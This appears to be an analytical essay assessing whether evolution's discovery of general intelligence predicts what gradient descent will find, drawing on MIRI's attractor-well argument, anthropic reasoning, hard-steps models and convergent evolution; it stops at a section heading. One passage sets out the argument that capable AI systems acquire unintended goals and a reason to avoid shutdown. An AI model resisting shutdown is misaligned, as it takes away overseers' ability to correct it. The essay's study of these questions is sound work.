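# Whether evolution's success with local search predicts what gradient descent will find

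## Local search and the argument that general intelligence is an attractor

Local search solves problems by making repeated small changes. It starts with a candidate solution, compares it with slightly altered versions, moves to one that scores better, and repeats, without considering distant alternatives. Computer scientists use it on problems such as planning delivery routes. Biologists have described natural selection in the same terms since the 1930s. Gradient descent, the method engineers use to train the neural networks behind current AI systems, is also local search.

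Natural selection produced human intelligence by local search. That intelligence is general, in that people solve problems across many domains, including ones where skill never helped their ancestors leave more children. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, gives astrophysics and category theory as examples in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*.

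Some writers infer from evolution's success that general intelligence must be easy for local search to reach from many starting points, and that gradient descent will therefore reach it too. They add that nothing comparable determines what goals the resulting mind will have. The prediction about gradient descent depends on why evolution succeeded and on how much the two searches have in common.

### Landscapes, peaks and attractors

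A walker in hilly country wants to get as high as possible but, in thick fog, can feel only the slope underfoot. The walker's east–west and north–south coordinates stand for two features of a design, such as the length and width of a wing, and altitude stands for how well the design works. The map represents the solution space, the set of all designs the search could in principle reach, and the map with its altitudes is called a landscape.

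Local search is like a walker who only steps uphill and stops at a local optimum, where every further step leads down. A much higher mountain may stand across the valley, but the walker would have to go down to reach it. Some peaks can be reached only from a small patch of ground. A peak where searches from many starting points end up is called an attractor. The argument that general intelligence is an attractor uses the word more loosely, for a whole family of peaks that share some property.

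*Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints* (Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons, 2019) defines landscapes and local search formally. A landscape consists of a set of points A, a function f that assigns each point a score, and a rule N that lists each point's neighbours. A point x is locally optimal if f(x) ≥ f(y) for every neighbour y, and globally optimal if f(x) ≥ f(y) for every point y in A. A local search may move only from x to a neighbour x′ with f(x′) > f(x).

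For evolution, the points are genomes, a genome's neighbours are those one mutation away, and the score is reproductive success. Mutation makes offspring slightly different from their parents, the better variants leave more descendants, and the population gradually moves uphill. The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced this picture in 1932, and it became known as a fitness landscape. For gradient descent, the points are settings of a network's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine what the network does. The score is the error on training examples, and lower is better, so the search moves downhill on what engineers call a loss landscape. At each step the computer works out how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that most reduces the error.

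Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, calls natural selection "basically the same process as gradient descent" in *AI is found, not designed*. But neither process quite fits the strict definition of local search. Chance can spread a harmful variant through a small population, and Sewall Wright thought this was useful. According to Genes to Genomes' *Sewall Wright Evolving Mendel*, he argued that large, freely mixing populations tend to get stuck on local peaks, while a population split into small groups explores more of the map. Gradient descent usually estimates the slope from a small batch of examples, so some of its steps also go the wrong way. In both processes, this noise sometimes moves the search off a minor peak.

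Local search can take a very long time even when it cannot get stuck. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2024), in *When is local search both effective and efficient?*, distinguish whether local search finds a good solution from whether it finds one quickly. They study landscapes whose points are strings of n zeros and ones, where each step flips one digit. Some of these landscapes have a single peak, keep a single peak however many digits are frozen, and offer an uphill path of at most n steps from any starting point, so nothing on them can trap a search. Yet one such landscape, the Klee–Minty cube, also contains an uphill path of 2ⁿ − 1 steps. With fifty digits, a short path to the peak takes at most fifty steps, while the long one takes more than a quadrillion.

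The rule for choosing among uphill steps can matter just as much. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez prove that, on a certain class of single-peaked landscapes, a search that takes any improving step at random reaches the peak quickly, while a search that always takes the steepest step needs exponentially many steps on some of these landscapes. These theorems are about strings of digits and do not carry over directly to genomes or networks. But they do show that when two local searches face the same landscape, with the same single attractor, only one of them may reach it in a reasonable time.

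### From evolved minds to engineered ones

The argument that evolution's success should encourage AI engineers is older than modern machine learning. Hans Moravec made it in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), written at Stanford after three decades of work on thinking machines had disappointed almost everyone. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was something like a hydra, with a primitive net of nerves and no brain. Octopuses nonetheless learn fast. Moravec describes a film of one that circled a corked bowl with a lobster inside, retreated several times in apparent frustration, then came back and pulled the cork. Birds do as well as most mammals or better on certain learning tests, using forebrain structures that mammals lack. Moravec argued that if intelligence arose separately in such different animals, it is easier to construct than people assume.

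Moravec then argues that if evolution has built a thing, designing an equally good one "is not an impossibly difficult task". Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane, and the early builders mainly lacked power. Moravec thought AI lacked computing power by a factor of about a million, and expected electronics to close the gap in ten years. His forecast that machines might reach human equivalence within the next decade failed, but it was based on his hardware estimate rather than the evolutionary argument, which includes no timeline.

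Moravec also gave an early explanation of why piecemeal search can work. Searching for the best assembly of many parts all at once takes effort that grows exponentially with the number of parts. If sub-assemblies are built first and then combined, the effort grows exponentially only with the size of each stage, and roughly linearly with the number of stages. On this view, evolution got from amino acids to animals because each level provided usable parts for the next.

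In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reduces the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution produced it, then humans can produce AI within centuries. The second premise is appealing because evolution works without prior intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should manage faster. Chalmers notes that one could resist the argument by holding that evolution had supernatural help, needed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or needed an enormous amount of luck. He still finds the argument plausible, and leaves open whether success would come from copying brains, artificial evolution or machine learning.

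In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this reasoning combines two arguments. The first takes evolution's success as a sign that the problem is fairly easy and assumes that human ingenuity can do the rest. That assumption needs separate support, and anyone who has enough of that support doesn't need the argument from evolution. The second argument is that we could rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of all the nervous systems on Earth within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer of the day managed 10¹⁶. They thought a more efficient search could save many orders of magnitude but could not say whether that meant five or twenty-five. They also noted, in a parenthesis, that the difficulty of finding intelligence depends on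 unknown facts about the space of algorithms, such as how much the shape of the landscape favours hill-climbing.

### The well and its free parameter

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, argues that good capabilities form "something like an attractor well" in the search landscape, where a ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. The argument does not rely on brilliant engineers or simulated evolution. Soares says many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and that a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie particular facts about adding up bags of apples. He offers the well as an explanation for how natural selection "managed to stumble into general intelligence" with no understanding or foresight. In his view, a system can do remarkable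 things without falling far into the well, since humans far outstrip chimpanzees but are still not very orderly thinkers in absolute terms.

But the well has a "free parameter", which is what the system is trying to achieve. No equally strong well pulls the system's objectives toward the ones its makers intended.

In a toy version of the landscape, x measures how far a system's reasoning falls short of accuracy, and y represents the goal it pursues. If the training error is L(x, y) = x², the slope is 2x in the x direction and zero in the y direction, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 multiplies x by 0.8 at every step and leaves y unchanged. After twenty steps, x is about one per cent of its starting value. A thousand runs from scattered starting points all end with x close to zero, but their values of y remain as scattered as they were at the start, because the error does not depend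 on y.

Real training limits which goals a network can have. A network that aimed at failing its tests would score badly, and gradient descent would soon change it. The dispute is about how wide a range of goals training still allows. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the range is very wide. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, reality "hits back", and the next update corrects the belief, so systems are pushed towards roughly the same answers to questions of fact. Training does not similarly correct a goal that matches the intended one on every training example but differs from it elsewhere. Yudkowsky says that this should hold for both natural selection and gradient descent.

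The toy example also counts against the pessimists, because it shows that a parameter can be free in Soares's sense without being random or beyond an engineer's control. "Free" means only that the score does not determine the parameter's value, and something else always does. In the toy example, y ends exactly where it started, so anyone who knew the starting point could predict the final goal perfectly. In a real network, the initial weights, the order of the training examples and any bias of the training method toward simple solutions could all help determine the values of free parameters.

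### The argument in premises

Soares never lays out the reasoning in steps. He makes the remark about natural selection in brackets, and says elsewhere in the post that he is summarising his position instead of arguing for it. Spelled out, the reasoning is as follows.

1. A blind local search, natural selection, found general intelligence.
2. Its success was not a stroke of luck.
3. The explanation is that general intelligence is a broad attractor.
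4. Gradient descent is the same sort of search, over a space that contains the same attractor.
5. So gradient descent, pushed far enough, will reach general intelligence too.
6. No comparable attractor fixes the goals of a generally intelligent system.
7. So the goals of the systems that gradient descent produces will not be the intended ones.

Hardly anyone in this debate denies premise 1, but what selection found is less clear than it looks. Soares reports, and sets aside, the reply that culture gave humans their advantage over other animals. Moravec also credited cultural evolution with most of the recent acceleration. If that is right, selection found an animal that learns well from other animals, and a good part of the astrophysics came from culture.

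Premise 2 requires evidence about how often evolution would succeed over many runs, but we have only one run, Earth's. Shulman and Bostrom contrast two scenarios: in one, a smooth path of small improvements leads to human-level intelligence on most planets with life, and in the other, only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ reaches it. Observers in either scenario would find that evolution had succeeded on their own planet, because planets where it failed would have no observers. Separate lineages on one planet, like Moravec's octopuses and birds, are the closest we have to repeated runs.

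Premise 3 needs a further argument, because evolution might have been bound to succeed simply because it searched so much. Shulman and Bostrom's figures describe a process that tested something like 10²⁵ neurons at a time for hundreds of millions of years. A search of that size will find a small, remote peak that a smaller search over the same ground would miss. To show that the attractor is broad, we would want evidence that weak searches find it as well as strong ones, or a theory of why such solutions should be common or easy to approach.

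The argument depends most on premise 4, which Soares defends least. Part of the premise is that selection and gradient descent would reach the same places at comparable speed if they searched the same landscape. The theorems about single-peaked landscapes show that similarity between two search methods does not guarantee this. The other part concerns the spaces they search. A genome is a compact recipe for growing a brain that then learns, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts the weights of the finished network. The two spaces have no points in common, so the searches can share an attractor only if "the same attractor" means a class of designs that do the same thing. Someone then has to argue that this class is easy to reach in both spaces.

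Unlike the earlier premises, step 5 can be tested directly, by examining how general trained networks' abilities are. The more of this evidence there is, the less the argument needs to rely on evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares already put the AI record first in *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, an online resource for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that gradient descent got far without anyone understanding intelligence, and mention natural selection as a second case.

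The evolutionary evidence for premise 6 is a single case, in which selection rewarded only the passing on of genes but produced humans who mostly want other things. Yudkowsky thinks this case is enough to shift the burden of proof, because it is the only known instance of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence. *Sharp Left Turn*, a sympathetic reader's review of Soares's post, proposes how something similar could happen in neural networks. Early in training, a network is a loose mixture of rules of thumb that together roughly serve some goals. The gradient favours whichever parts plan and act most effectively, so a more coherent planner that stores its goals in a different form may take over. Nothing in the gradient would preserve the old goals. The account is coherent, but no experiment is offered to support it, and its author admits to not understanding the problem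 well. Other writers reject the evolutionary case outright or think alignment is likely to generalise further than capabilities. The replies collected in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* include Quintin Pope's "Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn" and Beren Millidge's "Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities".

Even granting premise 6, step 7 does not follow, because engineers could still determine the goal by other means if the score leaves it open. Soares grants that people who foresee the problem have a better chance than natural selection did. To reach step 7, he adds the claim that growing capability tends to destroy whatever good behaviour training had produced. A capable system with almost any goal has reason to avoid being shut down, since it cannot pursue the goal afterwards, and that incentive works against a trained willingness to be shut down. Soares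 therefore expects some convergence in intermediate aims such as survival, while final goals vary.

### Four things a search can find

The statement that two searches "find the same thing" has at least four meanings, and the strength of the argument depends on which one it uses. If two teams each train a robot to cross a maze to the far corner, where a lamp always stands, and both robots learn to do it, then both searches have found the same capability. The robots' representations could still differ, if one network encodes position as a pair of coordinates and the other as distances to the nearest walls. Two robots that both used coordinates could differ in algorithm, if one worked out its route backwards from the corner and the other tried turnings and remembered the dead ends. The robots could also differ in goal, if one is heading for the corner and the other for the lamp, but nobody will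 observe this difference until someone moves the lamp.

The attractor argument requires evolution and gradient descent to converge on capability, but it doesn't require them to converge on algorithms, representations or goals. Moravec's example of birds and mammals, which reached similar abilities with different brain structures, supports the case for a broad attractor because it suggests that many designs will work. Soares and Yudkowsky lean toward a stronger view. Yudkowsky writes of a "relatively simple core structure" that explains why complicated thinking machines work, which amounts to a claim that capable minds share an algorithm at some level of abstraction. Shulman and Bostrom's easy world rests instead on "many simple, easily-discoverable algorithms". Either would make general intelligence easy to reach, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Evidence that networks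 share representations establishes neither, and it doesn't show that the networks share goals, since a system can represent human wishes in great detail without being motivated to fulfil them.

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) deny that gradient descent will find the solutions evolution found, such as friendship and honesty. They doubt that evolution itself would find them again if it restarted from about the level of jellyfish. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they guess that early humans predicted one another by using their own brains as a template, and that fellow feeling grew from there. They suggest that genes for building a real friend are also a simple way to build something that looks like a good friend, which mattered because the genome had little room for instructions. Gradient descent can store enormous numbers of conversational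 patterns, so it doesn't need this shortcut. These arguments concern goals and the particular machinery behind them, so once the four meanings are separated, they don't contradict the claim that both searches arrive at general capability.

It does make premise 4 harder to defend. Yudkowsky and Soares say that natural selection favours simple solutions much more sharply than gradient descent does. Yet the attractor is supposed to draw searches in because its core is simple. A method with a weaker preference for simplicity should be drawn less strongly to that core and have more ways to score well without it. The two writers come close to saying this when they offer a "wild guess" that the language models of 2024 were huge collections of relatively shallow patterns, with some deeper structure. They also allow that selection can sometimes learn deeper tricks, because it varies the whole way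 an organism grows, while gradient descent adjusts numbers within a fixed design.

They still expect the gap to close because developers may keep improving the same kind of model, find better ways to train long chains of reasoning, or discover a new architecture. By August 2025, they thought the newest models were less shallow than those from a year earlier. Their reasons are good, but they depend on engineers changing the search until it works, which is also what Moravec and Chalmers were confident would happen.

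## Whether evolution's success was luck: selection effects and convergent evolution

The second premise of the attractor argument is that natural selection did not find human intelligence by luck. Its one known success is weak evidence for this premise, because planets where it failed have no observers. Philosophers call this kind of bias an observation selection effect.

Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, explains the problem by comparing intelligence with sonar. Both evolved on Earth. An engineer could sensibly conclude from this that sonar isn't extremely hard to evolve, because if it were, we would expect to live on a planet without it. The same reasoning is suspect for intelligence, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet without intelligence.

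### What our existence can tell us

Shulman and Bostrom call their two scenarios Non-hard Intelligence, in which most planets with life produce human-level minds, and Hard Intelligence, in which only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. Bayes' rule tells us how some evidence E should change the odds between the two:

P(Non-hard | E) / P(Hard | E) = [P(Non-hard) / P(Hard)] × [P(E | Non-hard) / P(E | Hard)]

The last factor compares how probable the evidence, E, is under each hypothesis. E is the fact that intelligence evolved on our planet. If we imagine choosing Earth before life began, E is likely under Non-hard and has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ under Hard, so it all but proves Non-hard. If we imagine choosing only among planets with civilisations, E is certain under both hypotheses, so the last factor is 1 and E doesn't change the odds.

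Philosophers have proposed two rules for such cases. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers in your reference class, which might be all humans or all intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), which its defenders combine with SSA, your existence favours hypotheses on which many observers exist over those on which few do, other things being equal.

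Shulman and Bostrom show how SSA and SIA differ with an imaginary coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under SSA, you start with even odds. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it landed tails, so you should now think heads a hundred times as likely as tails. Under SIA, you start out thinking tails a hundred times as likely as heads, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Learning that you are in the first ten rooms cancels this, and you end with even odds.

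Under SSA, our existence is not evidence for either hypothesis. Every evolved intelligent being comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so someone who gave the two hypotheses even odds beforehand should still do so. Under SIA, our existence strongly favours Non-hard, because Non-hard produces about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us and the odds in its favour rise by that factor. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if all the other evidence made Hard a trillion trillion times as probable as Non-hard, someone who accepts SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard is false.

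That would settle premise 2 if SIA were sound, but SIA also has strange consequences. Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. SIA can also turn a slight suspicion that we live in a computer simulation into near-certainty, because simulated observers could vastly outnumber unsimulated ones. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such strong conclusions about the world from almost no evidence.

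The more recent *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) reaches the same conclusion as SSA on this question. It multiplies the probability that a particular person, Alice, exists by the probability of picking her from everyone who exists. If there are N observers, and each has a tiny chance ε of having exactly Alice's memories, the first probability is about Nε and the second is 1/N. N cancels, so Alice's existence does not directly favour a crowded universe over an emptier one. A longstanding problem for SSA is that its answers seem to depend on the choice of reference class. Brewer and colleagues argue that this choice makes no substantive difference as long as the class is large enough for the question, though they leave the formal theory for later work.

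SSA's implications also depend on the size of the universe. The part we can observe contains roughly 2 × 10²² stars, so if Hard were true and nothing existed beyond that part, there would almost certainly be no observers. Baak and Snoek (2026) use this kind of reasoning in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* to rule out the most pessimistic theories. If a theory predicts an average of n technological civilisations in the observable universe, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻ⁿ. They reject any n below 0.051, because it would make that chance less than 5 per cent. But there are presumably stars beyond the part we can observe, and in a large enough universe, even a success rate of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would produce observers somewhere.

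Baak and Snoek also rely on an objection by Daniel Whitmire, which concerns the origin of life but would apply equally to intelligence. If a coin has landed heads many times in a row, we test whether it is fair by asking how likely the run was before the tosses. Whitmire says we should likewise ask how likely life on Earth was before it began. But someone watching the coin would have seen the result even if it had landed tails, whereas nobody would have been around to see Earth stay lifeless. A closer comparison would be a contest that interviews only the people who tossed a hundred heads in a row. The interviews would show that someone had managed it, but not how many people had tried.

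Whether evolution was lucky also affects the proposal to rerun it on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that this would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). They assumed that each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects has the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to cover other animals. Simulating a neuron takes perhaps 1 FLOPS in a very abstract model, about 1,000 in a simple one, and up to 10¹⁰ in a very detailed one. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would therefore take about 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS, so their lower figure looks too low. More importantly, their estimate assumes that simulating one planet's history would be enough. If Hard is true, a programmer would have to simulate an enormous number of planets to be confident of a single success.

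### Hard steps and the timetable of life

Under SSA, we can still learn from facts about Earth's history that our existence did not guarantee, such as when we arrived. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably become uninhabitable in roughly another billion. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that this timing is suspicious. He saw no reason why the time evolution typically takes to produce a scientific civilisation, which depends on biology, should be similar to the time a planet stays habitable, which depends on its star.

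If evolution typically produced intelligent life in much less time than a planet stays habitable, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it typically takes far longer, intelligent life never evolves on most planets, and where it does, it often appears late in the habitable period. Carter concluded that the typical time is probably far longer than the habitable period, which would make intelligent life rare.

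He traced the difficulty to a few "hard steps", each of which is necessary and would take longer, on average, than the planet stays habitable. Suppose n such steps must happen in order within a window of length T, and that step i has a small, constant chance λᵢ of happening per unit of time once the previous step is complete. The probability of finishing all of them by time t is approximately

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ / n!

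Among planets that finish by time T, the share that had already finished by an earlier time t is the probability of finishing by t divided by the probability of finishing by T. The λs cancel, leaving (t/T)ⁿ. On these planets, the steps are distributed like n points placed at random on a line of length T. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces, whose average length is T/(n + 1).

With five hard steps and a window of 5.5 billion years, the expected gap is 5.5/6, or about 0.9 billion years. On average, the last step should come 4.6 billion years after the start, leaving 0.9 billion years, which is close to what we observe.

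The economist Robin Hanson compares the steps to locks, in an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote. People each have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. A lock that normally takes a hundred hours, or even a million years, will then seem to have taken about as long as one that normally takes one hour, because anyone it held up for longer ran out of time.

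When people appeared can limit how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were. If Earth was about four-fifths of the way through its habitable life at that point, the chance of finishing n hard steps so early, given that they all finish within that life, is 0.8ⁿ. That is 21 per cent for seven steps, but about two in ten billion for a hundred. We can therefore rule out a history that needed hundreds of lucky breaks, but not one that needed a single break with a chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

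By the same reasoning, Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor. If there were five hard steps and the last has only just happened, the chance that any of the other four also occurred in those six million years is roughly one in two hundred.

The model also omits a kind of difficulty that matters a great deal for local search. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that some early nervous systems could eventually develop into human-level brains and others could not, and that whichever kind appeared first took over the available niches. If nervous systems arise quickly but are usually of the wrong kind, evolution on most planets gets stuck at a local optimum. On the few planets where it doesn't, the timetable of evolution would look ordinary and would not reveal how lucky they had been.

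### Were there any hard steps?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) challenge the hard-steps model on geological and biological grounds in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They consider the five most popular candidates for hard steps in the literature: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with nuclei, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, close to the model's prediction, and each step seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues accept that this makes the model plausible, but they offer other explanations for both the spacing and the apparent uniqueness of the steps.

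An event may seem unique because the other lineages in which it happened died out. The ancestors of plants and algae acquired their photosynthetic organelles from bacteria more than a billion years ago, and an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired similar structures from a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Biologists long treated the first event as unique. They know of just three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, and if these had appeared and died out long ago, we would probably never have known about them. The first lineage to make an innovation can also fill its niche so thoroughly that no other lineage gets a chance to repeat it.

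Mills and colleagues explain the even spacing by changes in the environment. The air had almost no oxygen for roughly the first half of Earth's history. People need more than half of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the air has reliably held that much only for about the last 400 million years, or 9 per cent of the planet's history. If each innovation had to wait until conditions allowed it, people could have arrived late even if none of the steps was unlikely. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and they grant that the environmental changes may have needed luck, such as a planet with the right mass and chemistry.

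Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, considers this a defensible alternative but still finds the hard-steps model useful. Watson adds the slow environmental changes to the model as periods when the next step cannot happen. If a planet is habitable for a time T and these delays total Δ, the last of n steps should occur, on average, at time (nT + Δ)/(n + 1). Humans appeared about 4.6 billion years into Earth's habitable lifetime of about 5.7 billion years. The best fit is four steps if there were no delays, but between two and three if the delays total 1.5 billion years. One of these steps is the appearance of humans, and Watson's leading candidates for the others are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and complex cells.

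The disagreement also affects work on why we see no aliens. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) describes the criticism by Mills and colleagues as blunting the impact of "Grabby Aliens", a model by Hanson and others. Astronomers may be able to test the two views. If oxygen-releasing photosynthesis was a hard step, almost no other planets should have oxygen-rich air produced by life. If there were no hard steps, such air should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

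Much of this luck would not matter to an AI engineer. Nobody training a network has to wait for oxygen or invent the complex cell, so even an astronomically unlikely origin of life would not be evidence about how hard it is to design a mind. The relevant luck is whatever evolution needed to get from the first nervous systems to human beings. Oxygen matters less in that period, because much of it came after the air had become breathable.

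### Clever animals as repeated runs

Under SSA, our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved in our own ancestry, but not that anything like it evolved in other lineages. If intelligence also evolved separately in other animals, that is therefore evidence about how easily it evolves. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with echolocation. Suppose we give even odds to two hypotheses, that echolocation appears on 1 per cent of planets with observers like us, or that it appears on all of them. Because people could have evolved without echolocation, finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the first.

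Convergent evolution occurs when lineages independently evolve the same trait, which their common ancestor lacked. To judge whether the trait's evolution was luck, we also need to know what the ancestor had. If it had already evolved the difficult part, later lineages may have repeated only the easy part.

Apes provide the weakest evidence. Chimpanzees make tools and solve problems, but they and humans probably inherited most of those abilities from the same ancestor. Chimpanzees therefore show roughly where our own lineage stood six million years ago, and don't count as a separate case of intelligence evolving.

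Elephants are a more independent case. Their last common ancestor with humans lived about 100 million years ago, and Shulman and Bostrom cite evidence that elephants' tool use, sense of number and ability to recognise themselves in mirrors put them on a level with the great apes. Cetaceans, such as whales and dolphins, are another case. Some bottlenose dolphins wear sponges on their snouts for protection while they search the seabed for food. But elephants, dolphins and humans all descend from early mammals that already had a neocortex, the layered sheet of tissue that handles much of perception and planning in mammals. These animals therefore show that evolution can repeatedly expand a mammal's brain until it supports ape-like abilities, but not how hard it was to evolve a neocortex.

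The common ancestor of humans and corvids, the family of crows and ravens, lived about 300 million years ago. It had a backbone, a brain with the same main divisions as ours, and a pallium (the upper part of the forebrain), but not the neocortex that later developed from the pallium in mammals. A captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows make tools and pass on ways of using them, and corvids deceive rivals to protect their stores of food. Flexible problem-solving therefore evolved from a fairly simple vertebrate forebrain at least twice.

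Octopuses are the most independent case. Their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago and was also an ancestor of earthworms. Octopuses evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, along with good memories, visual signals and tool use. Together, these animals make it hard to believe that getting from a worm's nervous system to an ape's abilities took extraordinary luck.

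Nerve cells themselves may still have been a stroke of luck, because all these animals inherited them from a shared ancestor. That ancestor may also have had some less obvious advantage. Eyes are a favourite example of convergence, having evolved separately about forty times by one estimate. Yet Shulman and Bostrom point out that all eyes use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, including PAX6, which the common ancestor already had. Intelligence could similarly depend on a feature of the worm's nerve cells that did nothing remarkable at the time but made every later brain possible.

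These animals may also be less independent than their family tree suggests, because they share a planet. If the asteroid that killed most of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago allowed larger brains to evolve on land, then ravens, elephants and humans all benefited from the same accident. This applies less to octopuses, which live in the sea.

Shulman and Bostrom also question whether other animals' abilities could grow into ours. A chess program can beat any person at chess, yet engineers cannot easily adapt it to other tasks. Similarly, an octopus's way of solving problems might be impossible to scale up to human level. In the attractor argument's terms, these animals show that evolution repeatedly reached the same capability, but we would have to examine their brains to see whether it also reached the same algorithm.

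### How birds and mammals build similar circuits

Researchers have studied birds and mammals most closely. A bird's forebrain has clusters of cells where a mammal's has layers, but sensory information passes through a similar circuit in both. Biologists have long disagreed about whether birds and mammals inherited this circuit from their common ancestor or evolved it separately. Three papers in *Science* in 2025 addressed the question with new methods for measuring gene activity in individual cells.

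Rueda-Alaña and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, followed the development of sensory circuits in chicks, geckos and mice. Matching neurons formed in different regions and at different times, whereas they should have formed in matching places and at matching stages if the animals had inherited the circuit as a unit. The researchers concluded that birds and mammals probably evolved their more advanced sensory processing separately.

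Zaremba and colleagues, in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, compared brain cells from chickens with those from mice and reptiles. The inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells, were mostly of types that all these animals share. Many excitatory neurons, which activate other cells, had diverged, although those in the region of the hippocampus had changed little. The team also found convergence within the chicken brain. Neurons in two parts of the pallium that start out in different places became more alike in gene activity late in development.

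Hecker and colleagues found more evidence of inheritance in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*. They used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each type of cell. Some excitatory neurons in birds resembled neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian neocortex, which suggests that birds and mammals inherited part of these cells' genetic programme from a common ancestor.

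The papers suggest that evolution assembled similar circuits in different ways, at least partly from inherited components. This is stronger evidence than a crow's cleverness alone, because the wiring converged as well as the behaviour. It also weakens Moravec's use of birds as evidence that many designs will work. If bird and mammal forebrains contain similar circuits, there may be fewer good designs than their anatomy implies, though evolution can reach them by more than one route. Because birds and mammals share cell types, it remains unclear how much of the convergence was due to a lucky inheritance.

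### Replaying the tape of life

Biologists have argued about the wider question since the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould published *Wonderful Life* in 1989. The book is about the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit of fossils about 500 million years old, including many strange animals with no close living relatives. Gould thought that an observer at the time could not have predicted which of them would leave descendants. One of the less impressive was *Pikaia*, a small swimmer that he took to be close to the ancestry of all vertebrates. He argued that if we could replay the tape of life, small differences would change the outcome, and almost certainly nothing like us would appear.

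Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist whose work on these fossils Gould had celebrated, came to the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe* (2003), he collected hundreds of examples of convergence, including the camera-like eyes of octopuses and vertebrates. He argued that organisms have few good ways to survive and that evolution repeatedly finds them. On this view, if *Pikaia* had died out, some other lineage would eventually have produced something with human-like intelligence. Conway Morris did not think this makes aliens common, because life may rarely begin.

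The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Gould's argument is strongest for particular lineages, such as vertebrates, while Conway Morris's is strongest for general properties, such as sight. The attractor argument requires only that intelligence would evolve again, in whatever lineage. It would still hold if a rerun of evolution produced clever molluscs and no mammals, but not if no organism ever became much cleverer than a worm.

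The philosopher Russell Powell, in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), asks what kind of repetition would count against Gould. If two lineages produce the same trait because they inherited the same genes and ways of growing, the repetition may only show what that inheritance makes easy, and the inheritance could itself have been an accident. Repetition from very different starting points is better evidence that the trait would appear again if evolution were rerun. Powell thinks brains that combine information from the senses to guide an active body meet this standard, because arthropods, molluscs and vertebrates each evolved them independently. He is much more willing to see animal body plans as accidents of history.

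The biologist Jonathan Losos takes a middle position based on field studies and experiments. His *Improbable Destinies* (2017) describes how anole lizards evolved a similar set of specialists on each of four islands, Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. These include long-legged species that live near the ground and short-legged ones that live on twigs. But the lizards are close relatives in similar environments, and Losos finds convergence most reliable under those conditions. More distant relatives often respond to the same opportunity in different ways. New Zealand had almost no land mammals before people arrived, and birds such as the moa and the kiwi took over much of the mammals' role without coming to resemble them closely. Losos counts humans, like the platypus, among evolution's many one-off products.

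### Twelve flasks of bacteria

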